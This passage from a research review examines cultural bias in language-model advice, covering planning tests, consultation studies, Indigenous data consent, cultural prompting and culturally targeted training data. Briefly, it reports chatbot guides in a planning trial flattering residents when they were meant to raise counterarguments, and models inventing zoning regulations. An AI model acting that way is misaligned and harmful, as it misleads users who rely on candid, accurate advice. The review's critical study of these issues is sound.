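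Models from American developers scored 13.6 percentage points higher on the American scenarios than on the Chinese ones, while models from Chinese developers scored 1.7 points lower. Deng and colleagues conclude that the makeup of the training data is the main cause, but they did not examine any training data, and the individual scores make their conclusion doubtful.

| Model from an American developer | American scenarios | Chinese scenarios | Gap |
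|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 47.2 | +43.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 55.3 | 30.0 | +25.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 73.1 | 49.0 | +24.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.6 | 71.4 | +4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4 | 82.5 | +3.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.8 | 72.5 | +3.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.0 | 61.0 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.9 | 70.6 | +1.3 |

Three models produce most of the gap, which averages about three points for the other five. Gemini's result looks like a technical problem with the format of its answers or with the scoring. On simple multiple-choice questions about facts, it scored 97.5% in the American context and 40.7% in the Chinese one, where a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters scored 65.4%. It seems unlikely that Gemini knew so much less about Chinese planning than a model that small.

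Tulu's gap is also hard to attribute to pretraining text. Tulu 3 and one of the DeepSeek models in the study were built from the same pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The DeepSeek model did 3.4 points better on the Chinese scenarios than on the American ones, while Tulu did 24.1 points worse. The difference must come from what the developers did after pretraining, or from the test itself.

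The test mostly measures knowledge of planning rather than the ability to give advice. Even the level meant to test evaluation asks for technical terms, such as the name of a theory about cities with several centres. But good advice requires knowledge, and most models in *UrbanPlanBench* (2025), an earlier test based on Chinese planning exams, could not have passed the qualification. Claude Haiku 4.5's 82.5% on the Chinese scenarios suggests that newer models know much more.

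Deng and colleagues also describe how models handled a request for an exception to zoning rules, which govern what people may build where, in a case that set preserving a neighbourhood against affordable housing. The models typically listed every consideration and concluded that the decision should balance everyone's interests. The researchers regard this as a failure of professional judgment. Such a list is unhelpful to a planner who has to write a recommendation, but it may be what a resident needs to understand the dispute. The researchers also report that models invented regulations by mixing rules from different places and periods. This is more dangerous, because someone who trusts a confident answer with a made-up height limit could be refused a building permit.

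### How models describe a street

Planners also use models to assess places from photographs. In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed three models 3,000 street scenes from around the world. The models described each scene once with a neutral prompt and once from the perspective of each of seven world regions. The researchers measured how much the descriptions differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

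The neutral descriptions were closest to the European and North American ones, at a distance of 0.134, about 23% less than the average of 0.174 for the other six regions. When the models scored the scenes instead of describing them, the sub-Saharan African perspective moved the scores furthest from neutral. Scores for wealth and safety changed more than scores for beauty, which matters if a city uses the scores to choose which streets to renew.

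These distances compare a model's default with its own imitation of each region, as the comparison of default norms did for everyday behaviour. They don't show that Europeans see streets the way the model does. Models described 1,000 British and Irish photographs far more positively than local contributors did, averaging at least 0.82 on a sentiment scale, compared with 0.39 for the contributors. The models' descriptions were also much more alike. A model's default description of a street may therefore reflect a chatbot's cheerful tone as much as any culture.

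*SPAGBias* (2026) is a rare attempt to trace a bias about places through the stages of training. It tested how models associate 62 kinds of urban space with gender. The associations were present after pretraining, and two stages of post-training, instruction tuning and reward modelling, reinforced them. They were considerably stronger than real-world patterns. The study concerns associations rather than advice, but its method would suit a study of why models recommend trees.

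### Models in place of residents

Public consultation is slow and expensive, so some researchers have asked whether a model could predict what residents would say. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, compared eight open models with 843 Americans who had rated their support for affordable housing from 1 to 4, once for a project two miles from home and once for a project an eighth of a mile away. The researchers told the models which party each imaginary respondent favoured and whether they owned or rented their home. They measured how much more owners objected to a nearby project than renters did:

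change = support for the near project − support for the far project

contrast = average change among owners − average change among renters

If owners' support fell by 0.5 points and renters' by 0.2, the contrast would be −0.3. Among the real respondents, the contrast averaged −0.285 across Democrats, Republicans and Independents. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 came closest, at −0.242. Most of the other models showed a weak contrast, no contrast or a reversed one.

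Qwen's average was good, but it hid large errors. Qwen understated the contrast among Republicans and exaggerated it among Independents. Within a typical group, such as Democratic renters, its answers had only about a tenth of the variance of people's answers. Changing which project came first in the questionnaire shifted its contrast by 0.367, more than the entire human effect. A council that relied on Qwen would have learned roughly how owners and renters differ on average, but it would have missed most of the disagreement among its residents, which is a large part of what a consultation is meant to find out.

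Models can lose dissenting views even when real people supply them. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarised up to 1,000 opinions on a policy question, and people said whether they considered their own view a minority one. Every model's summaries represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. In a consultation about a pasture, a summary could easily leave out the views of six herders who use the land if several hundred townspeople want a park there.

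A chatbot that talks with residents one at a time could avoid this, but it may agree with them too readily. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) reports on a planning trial in which residents discussed street designs with chatbot guides. A minority of residents raised concerns that the researchers link to sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This is a defect because the guides were supposed to bring up counterarguments.

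Language barriers can keep people out of planning even when no AI is involved. *Language, Participation and Inclusivity in Urban Planning Processes in Mzuzu City, Malawi* (2025) reports that participation is high in community meetings, where planners speak local languages, but that a language barrier limits residents' participation in the city committees that make the final decisions. A translation tool could help in those committees. But if only the committees' minutes are posted online, a model trained on them will learn how the city made its decision and very little of what residents said in community meetings.

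### Consent before collection

Supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty hold that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern the collection and use of data about their lands, cultures and knowledge. In their view, developers who want to fill these gaps by adding such data to a corpus must first get those peoples' consent and give them control over it.

*IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) explains the main frameworks. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Canada's First Nations have an older set called OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. Under both, Indigenous communities are rights holders who can refuse, so they have more power than stakeholders whom a developer only consults.

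Some communities have already used that power. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, rejected companies' offers for its language recordings and wrote its own licence to govern their use. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project forbids unauthorised data mining and once demanded that an AI repository delete improperly taken material.

Azin and colleagues also reject the assumption that a large enough corpus will eventually contain all the cultural knowledge a model needs. Little Indigenous knowledge is available in digital form, and what is available was often written by outsiders. Adding more of those accounts to the training text would give a model more of the outsiders' view.

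In their own, slower project, the researchers spent about two years working with Inuit partners in the Canadian Arctic to develop a list of nine areas of knowledge, including land, food and governance. The partners asked for proper credit, for example for an Elder who develops a new term in Inuinnaqtun, an endangered dialect. The researchers then used software to find mentions of Indigenous knowledge in 417 public documents, totalling about 31,000 pages. An expert reviewed a fifth of the names and terms that one of their tools picked out and accepted about 95% of that sample. This shows that most of what the tool found was relevant, but the review didn't measure how much the tool missed.

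Consent is a difficulty even for this careful project. Its documents date from 1990 to 2023, and many concern contaminants in traditional food. A hunter who told a researcher in 1995 where the caribou were thin did not agree to let that information be used to build a chatbot. Posting the report on a public website doesn't supply that consent, so the researchers plan to have communities check the material before any AI system uses it.

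Refusing to share knowledge also has drawbacks. A community's younger members may get advice based on somebody else's land, and members may disagree about who is entitled to refuse. But a chatbot doesn't need the withheld knowledge to avoid the worst mistakes. When a user asks about planting trees on customary land, it can explain that the local rules may not be public and recommend talking to the people with rights there before ordering seedlings.

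## Correcting the answer through the prompt

A user or a developer can try to correct a model's advice without retraining it, by changing the prompt. The user can write in another language, add a country label (a sentence that says where the user is from), or use cultural prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a member of a named culture. Here is one family question in its plain form and with each correction:

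| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain question | My older brother wants to borrow my savings to open a shop, and our parents expect me to say yes. What should I do? |
| Another language | Kakak laki-laki saya ingin meminjam tabungan saya untuk membuka toko, dan orang tua kami berharap saya setuju. Apa yang sebaiknya saya lakukan? |
| Country label | I am from Indonesia. My older brother wants to borrow my savings... |
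| Cultural prompting | Answer as an average person who was born in Indonesia and lives there. My older brother wants to borrow my savings... |

The country label gives the model a fact about the user without saying how it should affect the advice. Cultural prompting asks for the opinion of a typical Indonesian, which isn't always what someone wants from an adviser. Developers can put either sentence in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message, so that users don't have to type it.

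### Writing in another language

In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) tested whether language alone changes a model's answers. They gave the same psychological measures in English and Chinese to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, and ran each measure 100 times in each language.

Some of the measures concerned social orientation, or how far people put themselves or their group first. In one, the models chose a pair of circles to represent a person's tie to a relative or colleague, with more overlap meaning a closer tie. Other measures concerned thinking style. For example, the models judged whether personality or circumstances explained someone's behaviour, and how likely two fighting kindergarteners were to become lovers as adults. In Chinese, both models chose more overlap, gave more weight to circumstances and expected more change.

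The study came closest to testing advice when it had GPT choose an advertising slogan for an insurance company. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* gives the options as "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance" and "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance". GPT tended to choose the first when prompted in English and the second when prompted in Chinese. Both recommendations may be sensible, because a company that asks in Chinese probably sells to Chinese speakers. The study didn't test which slogan would sell more insurance.

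*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Zhang and Lu as saying that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Those standards don't transfer well to models. An effect size is usually the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. People's answers vary widely, but 100 runs of one model can be almost identical, so even a small difference between the averages can produce a large effect size.

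*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports an extreme case in which DeepSeek rated a friend's depression at about 63 out of 100 in English and at exactly 40 every time in Chinese. Dividing that 23-point difference by the English answers' standard deviation of 2.5 gives an effect size of about 9, when 0.8 counts as large in studies of people. The difference in points is a better guide than the effect size to how much the advice changes.

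For *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four experiments and gave them in both languages to eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and ERNIE 4.5. Language had no overall effect in any of the experiments, though it affected a few models on particular tasks.

Sun and Wang could not replicate the original study exactly because Lu and colleagues had not released their test items. They also made the models justify every answer. In one experiment, they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages, which could have hidden an effect of language. The original result may well be right about GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, but users can't assume that a current model will become more family-minded when they switch to Chinese.

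In the studies of interpersonal advice and everyday norms, changing the language again made only a small difference to the advice, and it increased the variation in answers about norms more than their accuracy. Switching languages can also make answers worse. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) put 20 requests for advice, on subjects such as health, business and education, to models in English and five other languages. A model judge rated every model's English answers highest. The judge may have favoured English, but if the ratings are right, someone who writes in Swahili to get more local advice may get worse advice.

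### Answering as an average citizen

Much of the research on cultural prompting starts from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. Tao and colleagues asked five GPT models ten questions from international values surveys, in English. Survey respondents' answers to these questions place each of 107 countries and territories on a map with two axes. One axis runs from a concern with economic and physical security to self-expression, which includes tolerance and support for gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

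The researchers told each model to answer first as an average human being, then as one born and living in each country. They averaged the answers over ten wordings of the prompt, except for GPT-3, and measured how far the result lay from the country's real position:

distance = √((model's x − country's x)² + (model's y − country's y)²)

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, cultural prompting | Countries that came closer |
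|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

Telling a model to answer as someone from a given country brought its answers closer to that country's in most cases, sometimes by a lot. With GPT-4o, the distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But it rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan. GPT-4o's ordinary answers already matched Finland's almost perfectly, so the instruction could hardly improve them. GPT-4o's average gain of 0.85 units is much smaller than the shift Nguyen and Ahmad later produced in one model just by changing the tone of the prompt.

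Newer models have had mixed results. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a 24-question survey that scores them on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, then summed the differences between each model's scores and a country's. When the prompt named no culture, five of the eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, had scores closest to those of the United States.

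With cultural prompting, seven of the eight moved closer overall to the six countries tested, while Llama 3.1 moved further away. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance fell from 1,037 to 792. That is a drop of 24%, although the paper reports 31% because it divides by the wrong total. It gives improvements of 17% for GPT-5 and 13% for Claude Opus 4, which may contain the same error. The results also differed by country:

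| Country the models answered for | Change in distance, all eight models combined |
|---|---|
| India | −22% |
| Japan | −19% |
| China | −17% |
| United States | −13% |
| Iran | +4% |
| France | +14% |

Every model that answered as a French person gave answers closer to those of the United States than to those of France. GPT-5's answers, for instance, were 159 points from France and 75 from the United States. The models may have a general picture of Western countries that is mostly American, though the study didn't test this.

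The survey measures models only roughly. On ten of the 24 questions, the average answers hardly varied between models or countries, so one or two questions largely determine each dimension's score. Luther and Brown also centred the scores within the set of answers they had collected, so a model's distance from a country depends partly on what else was in the test. DeepSeek-V3 was 97 points from the United States in this paper and 69 in their other paper.

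That other paper, Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, compared cultural prompting with a change of language. These are six models' combined distances from China:

| Language of the prompt | No country named | Told to answer for China |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,350 | 948 |
| Chinese | 1,145 | 1,059 |

Naming China in an English prompt worked best on average, but GPT-4.1's answers were closest to China when the prompt was in Chinese and named no country. GPT-5's answers were never close to China, and both DeepSeek models' answers were closer to the United States than to China in every condition.

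A larger study, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), reached similar conclusions with ten models, 63 survey questions and 11 languages. Naming a culture improved the match with people's answers more than changing the language did, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. Neither method overcame the models' leaning toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

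All of these results concern survey answers. For advice, Won and Hu found that asking a model to play a native speaker has a different effect from having it answer in that speaker's language. They also told models to answer in English as native speakers of each of their twelve languages, and these models recommended confrontation in 32.3% of cases. That is closer to the rate for ordinary English than to the lower rate for answers in the languages themselves. The role-played advice contained more warm and sociable words than the answers in those languages, but paid less attention to the other person's feelings and gave less help with planning what to do.

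In one example, the user's boyfriend responds to all criticism with "I didn't mean to". When answering in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that the feedback wasn't an attack and was meant to improve the relationship. When prompted to answer in English as a Korean speaker, it suggested telling him to take responsibility. Without ratings from Koreans, the comparison shows only that one method can't substitute for the other.

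Researchers can also push a model toward a culture by adjusting its internal activity while it writes, a method called inference-time steering. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) used model judges to score the steered text for cultural faithfulness, fluency and rarity. Nobody appears to have tested whether steering improves advice.

### Support for people in distress

Cultural prompting is better tested on real people's problems, with people from the same culture judging the answers. *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* (Liu, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) did this with CultureCare, a dataset of 462 Reddit posts by people in distress from Arabic, Chinese, German and Jewish backgrounds. In one, a 17-year-old from Sudan with anger issues rules out therapy because of the stigma and wonders whether boxing might help.

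Annotators from each culture marked 1,729 expressions of distress and 1,523 "cultural signals" such as values, norms and slang. The researchers then had three small open models reply to the posts with five kinds of prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini scored the replies from 1 to 5, and this table averages its scores over the three models:

| What the prompt contained | Emotional support | Cultural awareness |
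|---|---|---|
| An instruction to reply as a Reddit user | 4.24 | 3.24 |
| A role as someone from the poster's culture | 4.21 | 3.46 |
| Guidelines based on a test of counsellors' cultural competence | 4.54 | 3.49 |
| The annotators' notes on the post | 4.50 | 3.46 |
| Role, guidelines and notes together | 4.45 | 3.82 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that role-play alone is not enough. The clearest evidence is that it didn't improve emotional support. On cultural awareness, role-play did about as well as the guidelines or the notes, and better than either for Llama, but combining all three worked best.

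Human judges broadly supported the combination. Two people from each culture ranked the replies, and for cultural awareness they always preferred a prompt that included the annotators' notes, with or without the other additions. Two psychologists who reviewed 200 responses agreed that the models' replies avoided adding to the poster's distress 80% of the time, compared with 28% for Reddit users' replies.

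An ordinary chatbot has no annotator to mark what matters in a message, so these scores probably overstate what a prompt can achieve in practice. Replies also scored higher for showing knowledge of the culture, which isn't the same as helping, and the researchers didn't ask the people who wrote the posts what they thought of the replies. But the notes mostly pointed to things those people had already written, such as the Sudanese teenager's remark about stigma, so part of the improvement came from making better use of those details.

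### When the user isn't typical

Moving a model's survey answers closer to a country's average doesn't necessarily improve its advice, and Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that survey answers predict how a model behaves in everyday use. Their results include Jordan, where a woman who disagrees with her father about whom to marry already knows what most people around her think. A model that answers as the average Jordanian will repeat the majority's view, though she may have turned to a chatbot to hear a different one.

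Matching local attitudes can also make advice worse. In the study of depression, DeepSeek's stated likelihood of recommending a therapist for the same symptoms was about 73 out of 100 when the prompt was in English and the role was American, and 36 when both were Chinese. The lower figure may fit a society where therapy carries more stigma. Liu and colleagues warn that bluntly urging therapy can deepen someone's shame. A good adviser could respond to that risk by suggesting a discreet way to get help, while staying just as willing to recommend it.

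*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li et al., 2026) measured how far information about a user's group pulls a model's answers toward the group's average. The study took 1,000 people's answers to 55 questions from the World Values Survey and had seven models answer for each person under three conditions. The model received no information about the person, a profile with details such as age, education, occupation and continent, or a conversation about careers or investments written to suit the person's profile.

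The researchers correlated the model's answers with the person's own. They also counted how often the model's answers were closer to the middle of the person's group than the person's own answers were. Comparing people with others in their group gives about 50% on this second measure, so a higher figure suggests that the model treats people as more typical than they are. The table shows four of the seven models, with the two conversation topics averaged:

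| Model | Match, no information | Match, profile | Match, conversation | Closer to the group, profile | Closer to the group, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |

Profiles improved the match for five of the seven models, but usually pulled the answers toward the group. Any sensible guess would produce some of this pull. If three people in a group answer a question with 1, 3 and 5, a model given only their group does best by guessing 3 for all three, though it will be wrong about two. Such a guess does harm when an adviser treats it as a fact about the user.

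The conversations reduced the pull toward the group in every model. Zhong and colleagues see this as better preservation of individuality, but answers can move away from the group's views without moving closer to the person's. In four of the seven models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, answers matched the person's views slightly less well after a conversation than with no information at all. A chat about investments may reveal little about someone's views on religion or family. The profiles named a continent, not a country, so naming a country could have a stronger or weaker effect than these figures suggest.

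### Asking about the family first

All three corrections work only if someone realises that the answer needs correcting. The friend in Barkin's story received fluent advice in Indonesian and had no obvious reason to add a country label. A developer could add the label automatically from the user's location, but a Dutch engineer in Jakarta would then get advice meant for Indonesians, and an Indonesian nurse in Rotterdam would not.

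The model could instead ask about the user's circumstances before advising on the brother's shop: what the savings are for, whether the brother has repaid earlier loans, and what would happen in the family if the user refused. These questions would suit a family in Ohio as well as one in Indonesia. The answers would reveal more about the family's expectations than the word "Indonesia" does, and advice based on them would help a user who disagrees with those expectations as much as one who shares them.

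The evidence for asking first is indirect. CultureCare suggests that models give better support when the prompt draws attention to what a person has said about their situation. Zhong and colleagues examined 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. In three of the four models they tested, these conversations moved answers away from the group average significantly more than profiles did. The models in these two studies did not ask questions to improve their advice about a family.

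*Tailored to you* (2026) tested chatbots personalised with a survey of the user or with memory of earlier conversations. After a week of asking for advice, users of the memory version or an ordinary chatbot were less comfortable seeking advice from other people than before. Users of the survey version showed no similar decline. This is encouraging for those who want chatbots to supplement the family rather than replace it, but the result doesn't show whether the chatbot's advice was good.

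In a simple, direct test, researchers could recruit people with real family problems and randomly assign them to receive a model's advice with no added information in the prompt, with a country label, or after answering three questions from the model. Participants could rate the advice immediately and a month later, when they would know how their families had reacted.

Asking users questions also has drawbacks. Someone in a crisis may not want to answer, and the answers give a company private details about relatives who never agreed to share them. How a chatbot stores the answers could also matter. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a summary of values as a form of memory alongside the profile, the share of users it placed closer to their group rose from 81% to 93%. Storing what a user said may be safer than labelling the user "family-oriented".

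To generate useful questions, a model also needs information about how families differ. In some families, money that passes between brothers is a loan with a repayment date. In others it is a contribution, and the giver may ask for help in return years later, when a child needs school fees. A model whose training text covers only the first arrangement will generate questions about the repayment schedule.

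## Correcting the model through its training data

Prompts mostly draw on what a model has already learned. To change what it learns, a developer has to add or rearrange training text.

### Selecting cultural examples or labelling them

The cheapest approach is for developers to make better use of the examples they already have. Sahu and colleagues, who measured how much public training data concerns culture, tried this in two ways with Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model. They translated 50,000 English prompts from the Dolci post-training data into 66 other languages. This gave them 3.1 million examples, about 15% of which had a cultural tag.

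In one trial, they fine-tuned the finished Tiny Aya chatbot on that 15% alone. In the other, they started from the pretrained model and used all 3.1 million examples, once unchanged and once with cultural markers, which are tags for an example's cultural content, place, subject and task. Because the trials started from different models, results can be compared fairly only within each trial.

| Test (% correct) | Finished chatbot | After cultural fine-tuning | Pretrained model, trained without markers | Pretrained model, trained with markers |
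|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (etiquette) | 70.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 | 73.4 |
| BLEnD (everyday life in 16 places) | 32.8 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 67.0 | 67.0 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| MGSM (maths) | 60.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Global MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.5 | 51.9 | 44.9 | 47.2 |

NormAd describes a small incident, such as a guest in India passing the salt with her left hand, and the model must judge whether the behaviour was acceptable there. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes, for instance by naming the rude guest when the text doesn't indicate who was rude.

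Fine-tuning on the cultural examples barely improved the model's performance on etiquette and lowered its maths score by five points. Sahu and colleagues suspect that examples written for the purpose would work better than examples filtered out of a general dataset. That is plausible, since many of the filtered examples were tagged as cultural because of a passing reference.

The markers work as follows:

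1. The labelling model's tags for each example become its markers. A request for an email to a boss in Korea, for instance, gets one marker for Korea, one for the writing task and one for conduct that depends on the situation.
2. The researchers put the markers at the end of the prompt and again at the start of the answer that the model learns to imitate.
3. In half of the examples they delete every marker from the prompt. They also delete about half of an example's markers at random.
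4. They train the model on the result in the ordinary way.

People don't type markers when they ask a question, so a model trained only on prompts with markers might come to depend on them. Training it on prompts without markers, paired with answers that begin with them, teaches it to infer from the question alone that Korean manners matter and to note this before starting the email. It can then do the same for an ordinary user.

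The marked model even beat the finished chatbot on etiquette. It remained almost 20 points behind on stereotypes, so the markers did not make up for the chatbot's larger and better training data.

The gain of eight points on etiquette also depends on how the researchers asked the questions. The figures above come from multilingual questions that the model answered immediately. Sahu and colleagues also asked in English, and had the model reason step by step before answering:

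| How the model answered NormAd | Finished chatbot, before and after cultural fine-tuning | Pretrained model, trained without and with markers |
|---|---|---|
| English, immediately | 74.3 → 77.7 | 72.6 → 75.4 |
| English, step by step | 74.9 → 76.1 | 70.6 → 66.9 |
| Multilingual, immediately | 70.8 → 71.0 | 65.4 → 73.4 |
| Multilingual, step by step | 72.6 → 73.0 | 68.6 → 64.7 |

With step-by-step reasoning, the markers lowered the score by about four points in both cases. Cultural fine-tuning, which had seemed to fail, helped a little in all four cases. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be chance. Still, on this evidence, a developer whose chatbot reasons before it answers has little reason to add markers.

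The choice of tests may also have made the markers look more effective than they are. The markers helped on NormAd and BBQ but not on BLEnD. The instructions for the labelling model illustrated two of the cultural tags with sample questions from NormAd and BBQ, and used none from BLEnD. The tags may therefore fit those two tests unusually well, although the samples did not put test answers into the training data. All five tests also have fixed answers, so neither trial shows whether the model would give better advice about a brother's shop.

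### Examples written by models

Writing cultural examples by hand is slow, so researchers often have language models write them. In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) used this method to make models less likely to insult or stereotype 11 cultures, each defined by its main language. They had a model without safety training turn World Values Survey questions into hostile ones, such as how Arab xenophobia stops Arabs from accepting new technology. Seven students per culture then checked that the test questions were meaningful and harmful.

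For some training pairs, the researchers matched a safe answer from a Llama model with a harmful one from Mistral. In others, both answers were safe, and GPT-4 picked the better one. The paper describes the data as containing feedback from diverse annotators, but models made these choices.

In the paper's own tests, a training method called ORPO cut the rate of harmful answers from Mistral's seven-billion-parameter model from 72% to 2% on questions specific to one culture, and from 18% to 3% on questions that the researchers reused for every culture. (The paper's introduction gives a fall from 72% to 3%, which mixes the two sets.) The training method mattered at least as much as the data. After direct preference optimisation on the same data, Mistral still gave harmful answers to 39% of the culture-specific questions and 15% of the reused ones, and the rate for a small model called Phi rose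 from 9% to 33% on the reused questions.

Mistral answered in its own words, which is closer to real use than multiple choice. But the test measures whether a model avoids endorsing an insult, and someone who wants help with a family quarrel doesn't ask the kind of question the test uses.

Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *CAReDiO*, wanted examples that are typical of a culture and also set it apart from others. A model answers a question about, say, China while playing 21 people: 15 ordinary people of varied backgrounds, three experts on the culture and three researchers who compare cultures. In each role, it then estimates how likely the answer is to come from China. The answer's first score is

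typicality = average over roles of [ln P(culture | question and answer) − ln P(culture | question)]

If a role assigns China a probability of 20% from the question alone and 60% after seeing the answer, the answer scores ln(0.6 / 0.2), or about 1.1. An answer that someone from any country might give leaves the probability at 20% and scores zero. A second score is higher for answers that differ from the ones the model produces for other cultures. The program keeps the best answer, rewrites the question to draw out more answers like it, and repeats.

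Answers score higher on both measures if a reader can recognise them as Chinese, which works better for a quiz on customs than for advice. "Ask your brother what happens if the shop fails" may be the most useful thing to tell someone in Shanghai, but it would score close to zero because it is just as useful in Mexico City. Training a model on the highest-scoring answers could therefore lead it to caricature Chinese culture.

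People from the cultures did take part in the checking. Native annotators rated the examples as more accurate and more central to their culture than those in rival datasets. Three people from each of four countries (the United States, China, Japan and Poland) also preferred a trained model's free answers to those of the alternatives. For a wider comparison, Yao and colleagues used value-related questions from PRISM, a collection of real conversations between chatbots and people in 75 countries, and scored the answers from 1 to 5:

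| Model | No instruction or training | Told to answer as someone from the culture | Trained on CAReDiO examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 2.10 | 3.36 | 3.87 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 2.17 | 4.57 | 4.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.13 | 4.27 | 4.34 |

For the two larger models, one instruction in the prompt worked nearly as well as training. For the small one, training added about half a point. That model reached its best PRISM score with as few as 100 examples per culture, and it improved even when it had generated the examples itself. It can't have learned many new facts about a society from 100 examples of its own output, so the training probably taught it to use information it already had. Its score on the harder version of a quiz about customs rose only from 38.9% to 40.2%, which supports this explanation.

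Length may also explain part of the gain. CAReDiO's examples are about twelve times as long as those in a hand-compiled collection, and detailed free answers often score higher. On the customs quiz, where length can't help, a model trained on the hand-compiled collection scored almost exactly the same (40.1%).

Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *AlignCultura*, relied even more on models. They took prompts from Banerjee's collection and had one model sort them into UNESCO's categories of culture. Llama 3.1 wrote more prompts for the sparse categories, and GPT-4.1 answered the prompts. Llama 3.1 then kept only the answers it rated helpful, harmless and honest, which left 1,500 examples in English. Three graduate researchers checked the sorting of 100 prompts. The paper does not report that people from the cultures concerned judged the answers.

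More than half of the examples fall into two of the 30 categories, both for festivals, and no category is about family disputes or meetings. The paper's illustration is a question about whether to serve alcohol at family gatherings. The preferred reply explains that practices vary and that a respectful host considers everyone's preferences. This is unobjectionable, but it doesn't help a host whose uncle drinks and whose grandmother disapproves decide what to do.

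Kashyap and colleagues compared existing models on their new dataset, so the improvements they report don't come from training on it. CulturePark, an earlier model with cultural training, made at least one cultural error in 36% of its answers, compared with 55% for an ordinary Qwen model. This is some evidence that cultural training helps, though automatic judges scored the answers.

### Models trained and judged by other models

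In this chain, one model wrote hostile questions, a second sorted them, a third answered them and a fourth approved the answers. Kashyap and colleagues argue that using different models for sorting and answering prevents circularity. This stops a model from approving its own work, but different models learn from much of the same web text and can make the same mistakes.

Suppose a model has learned from web pages that Javanese families always defer to the eldest son. It generates a thousand examples based on that claim, and a second model is trained on them. A third model, trained on the same web pages as the first, then rates the second as culturally aware. The scores rise at every step without anyone checking the claim with Javanese families.

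The problem is worse when the same program helps check the training data and judge the trained model. Banerjee and colleagues used a safety classifier, Llama Guard, to confirm which training answers were safe, then used it again alongside GPT-4 to judge the trained models. Human experts reviewed only the cases where Llama Guard and GPT-4 disagreed. The trained models may therefore have learned, in part, to give answers that Llama Guard accepts.

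Eriksson and colleagues' results suggest that two errors would get through: making societies too similar and attributing differences to the wrong society. CAReDiO's second score rewards contrast, so it might counteract the first error. It can't correct the second error, and might make it worse by selecting the most striking differences whether or not they are real.

Model-written data is still useful because it is cheap, and the native annotators' approval of CAReDiO's examples shows that it needn't be bad. The process also no longer relies on models alone once people from the society write the questions, choose between the answers or judge the finished advice. Judging the advice is probably the best use of a small budget, because it can expose errors from any earlier stage.

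### Models built for one country

Several countries are building their own models, partly in the hope that these will fit local life better. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, tested six Indian models against six general-purpose ones. Four of the Indian models had a clear parent among the others, so the researchers could compare their knowledge of customs directly:

| General model → Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the United States |
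|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only Aryabhatta scored higher than its parent model on knowledge of India. Sarvam-M, the strongest of the Indian models, also did worse than its parent, Mistral, on 29 NormAd questions about Indian etiquette. It scored 35% and Mistral scored 61%, when guessing would give 33%. For example, Sarvam-M labelled passing the salt with the left hand acceptable, while Mistral correctly did not. Agarwal and colleagues counted unusable answers as wrong, but this probably doesn't explain the lower score, because Sarvam-M scored four points higher than Mistral on American etiquette.

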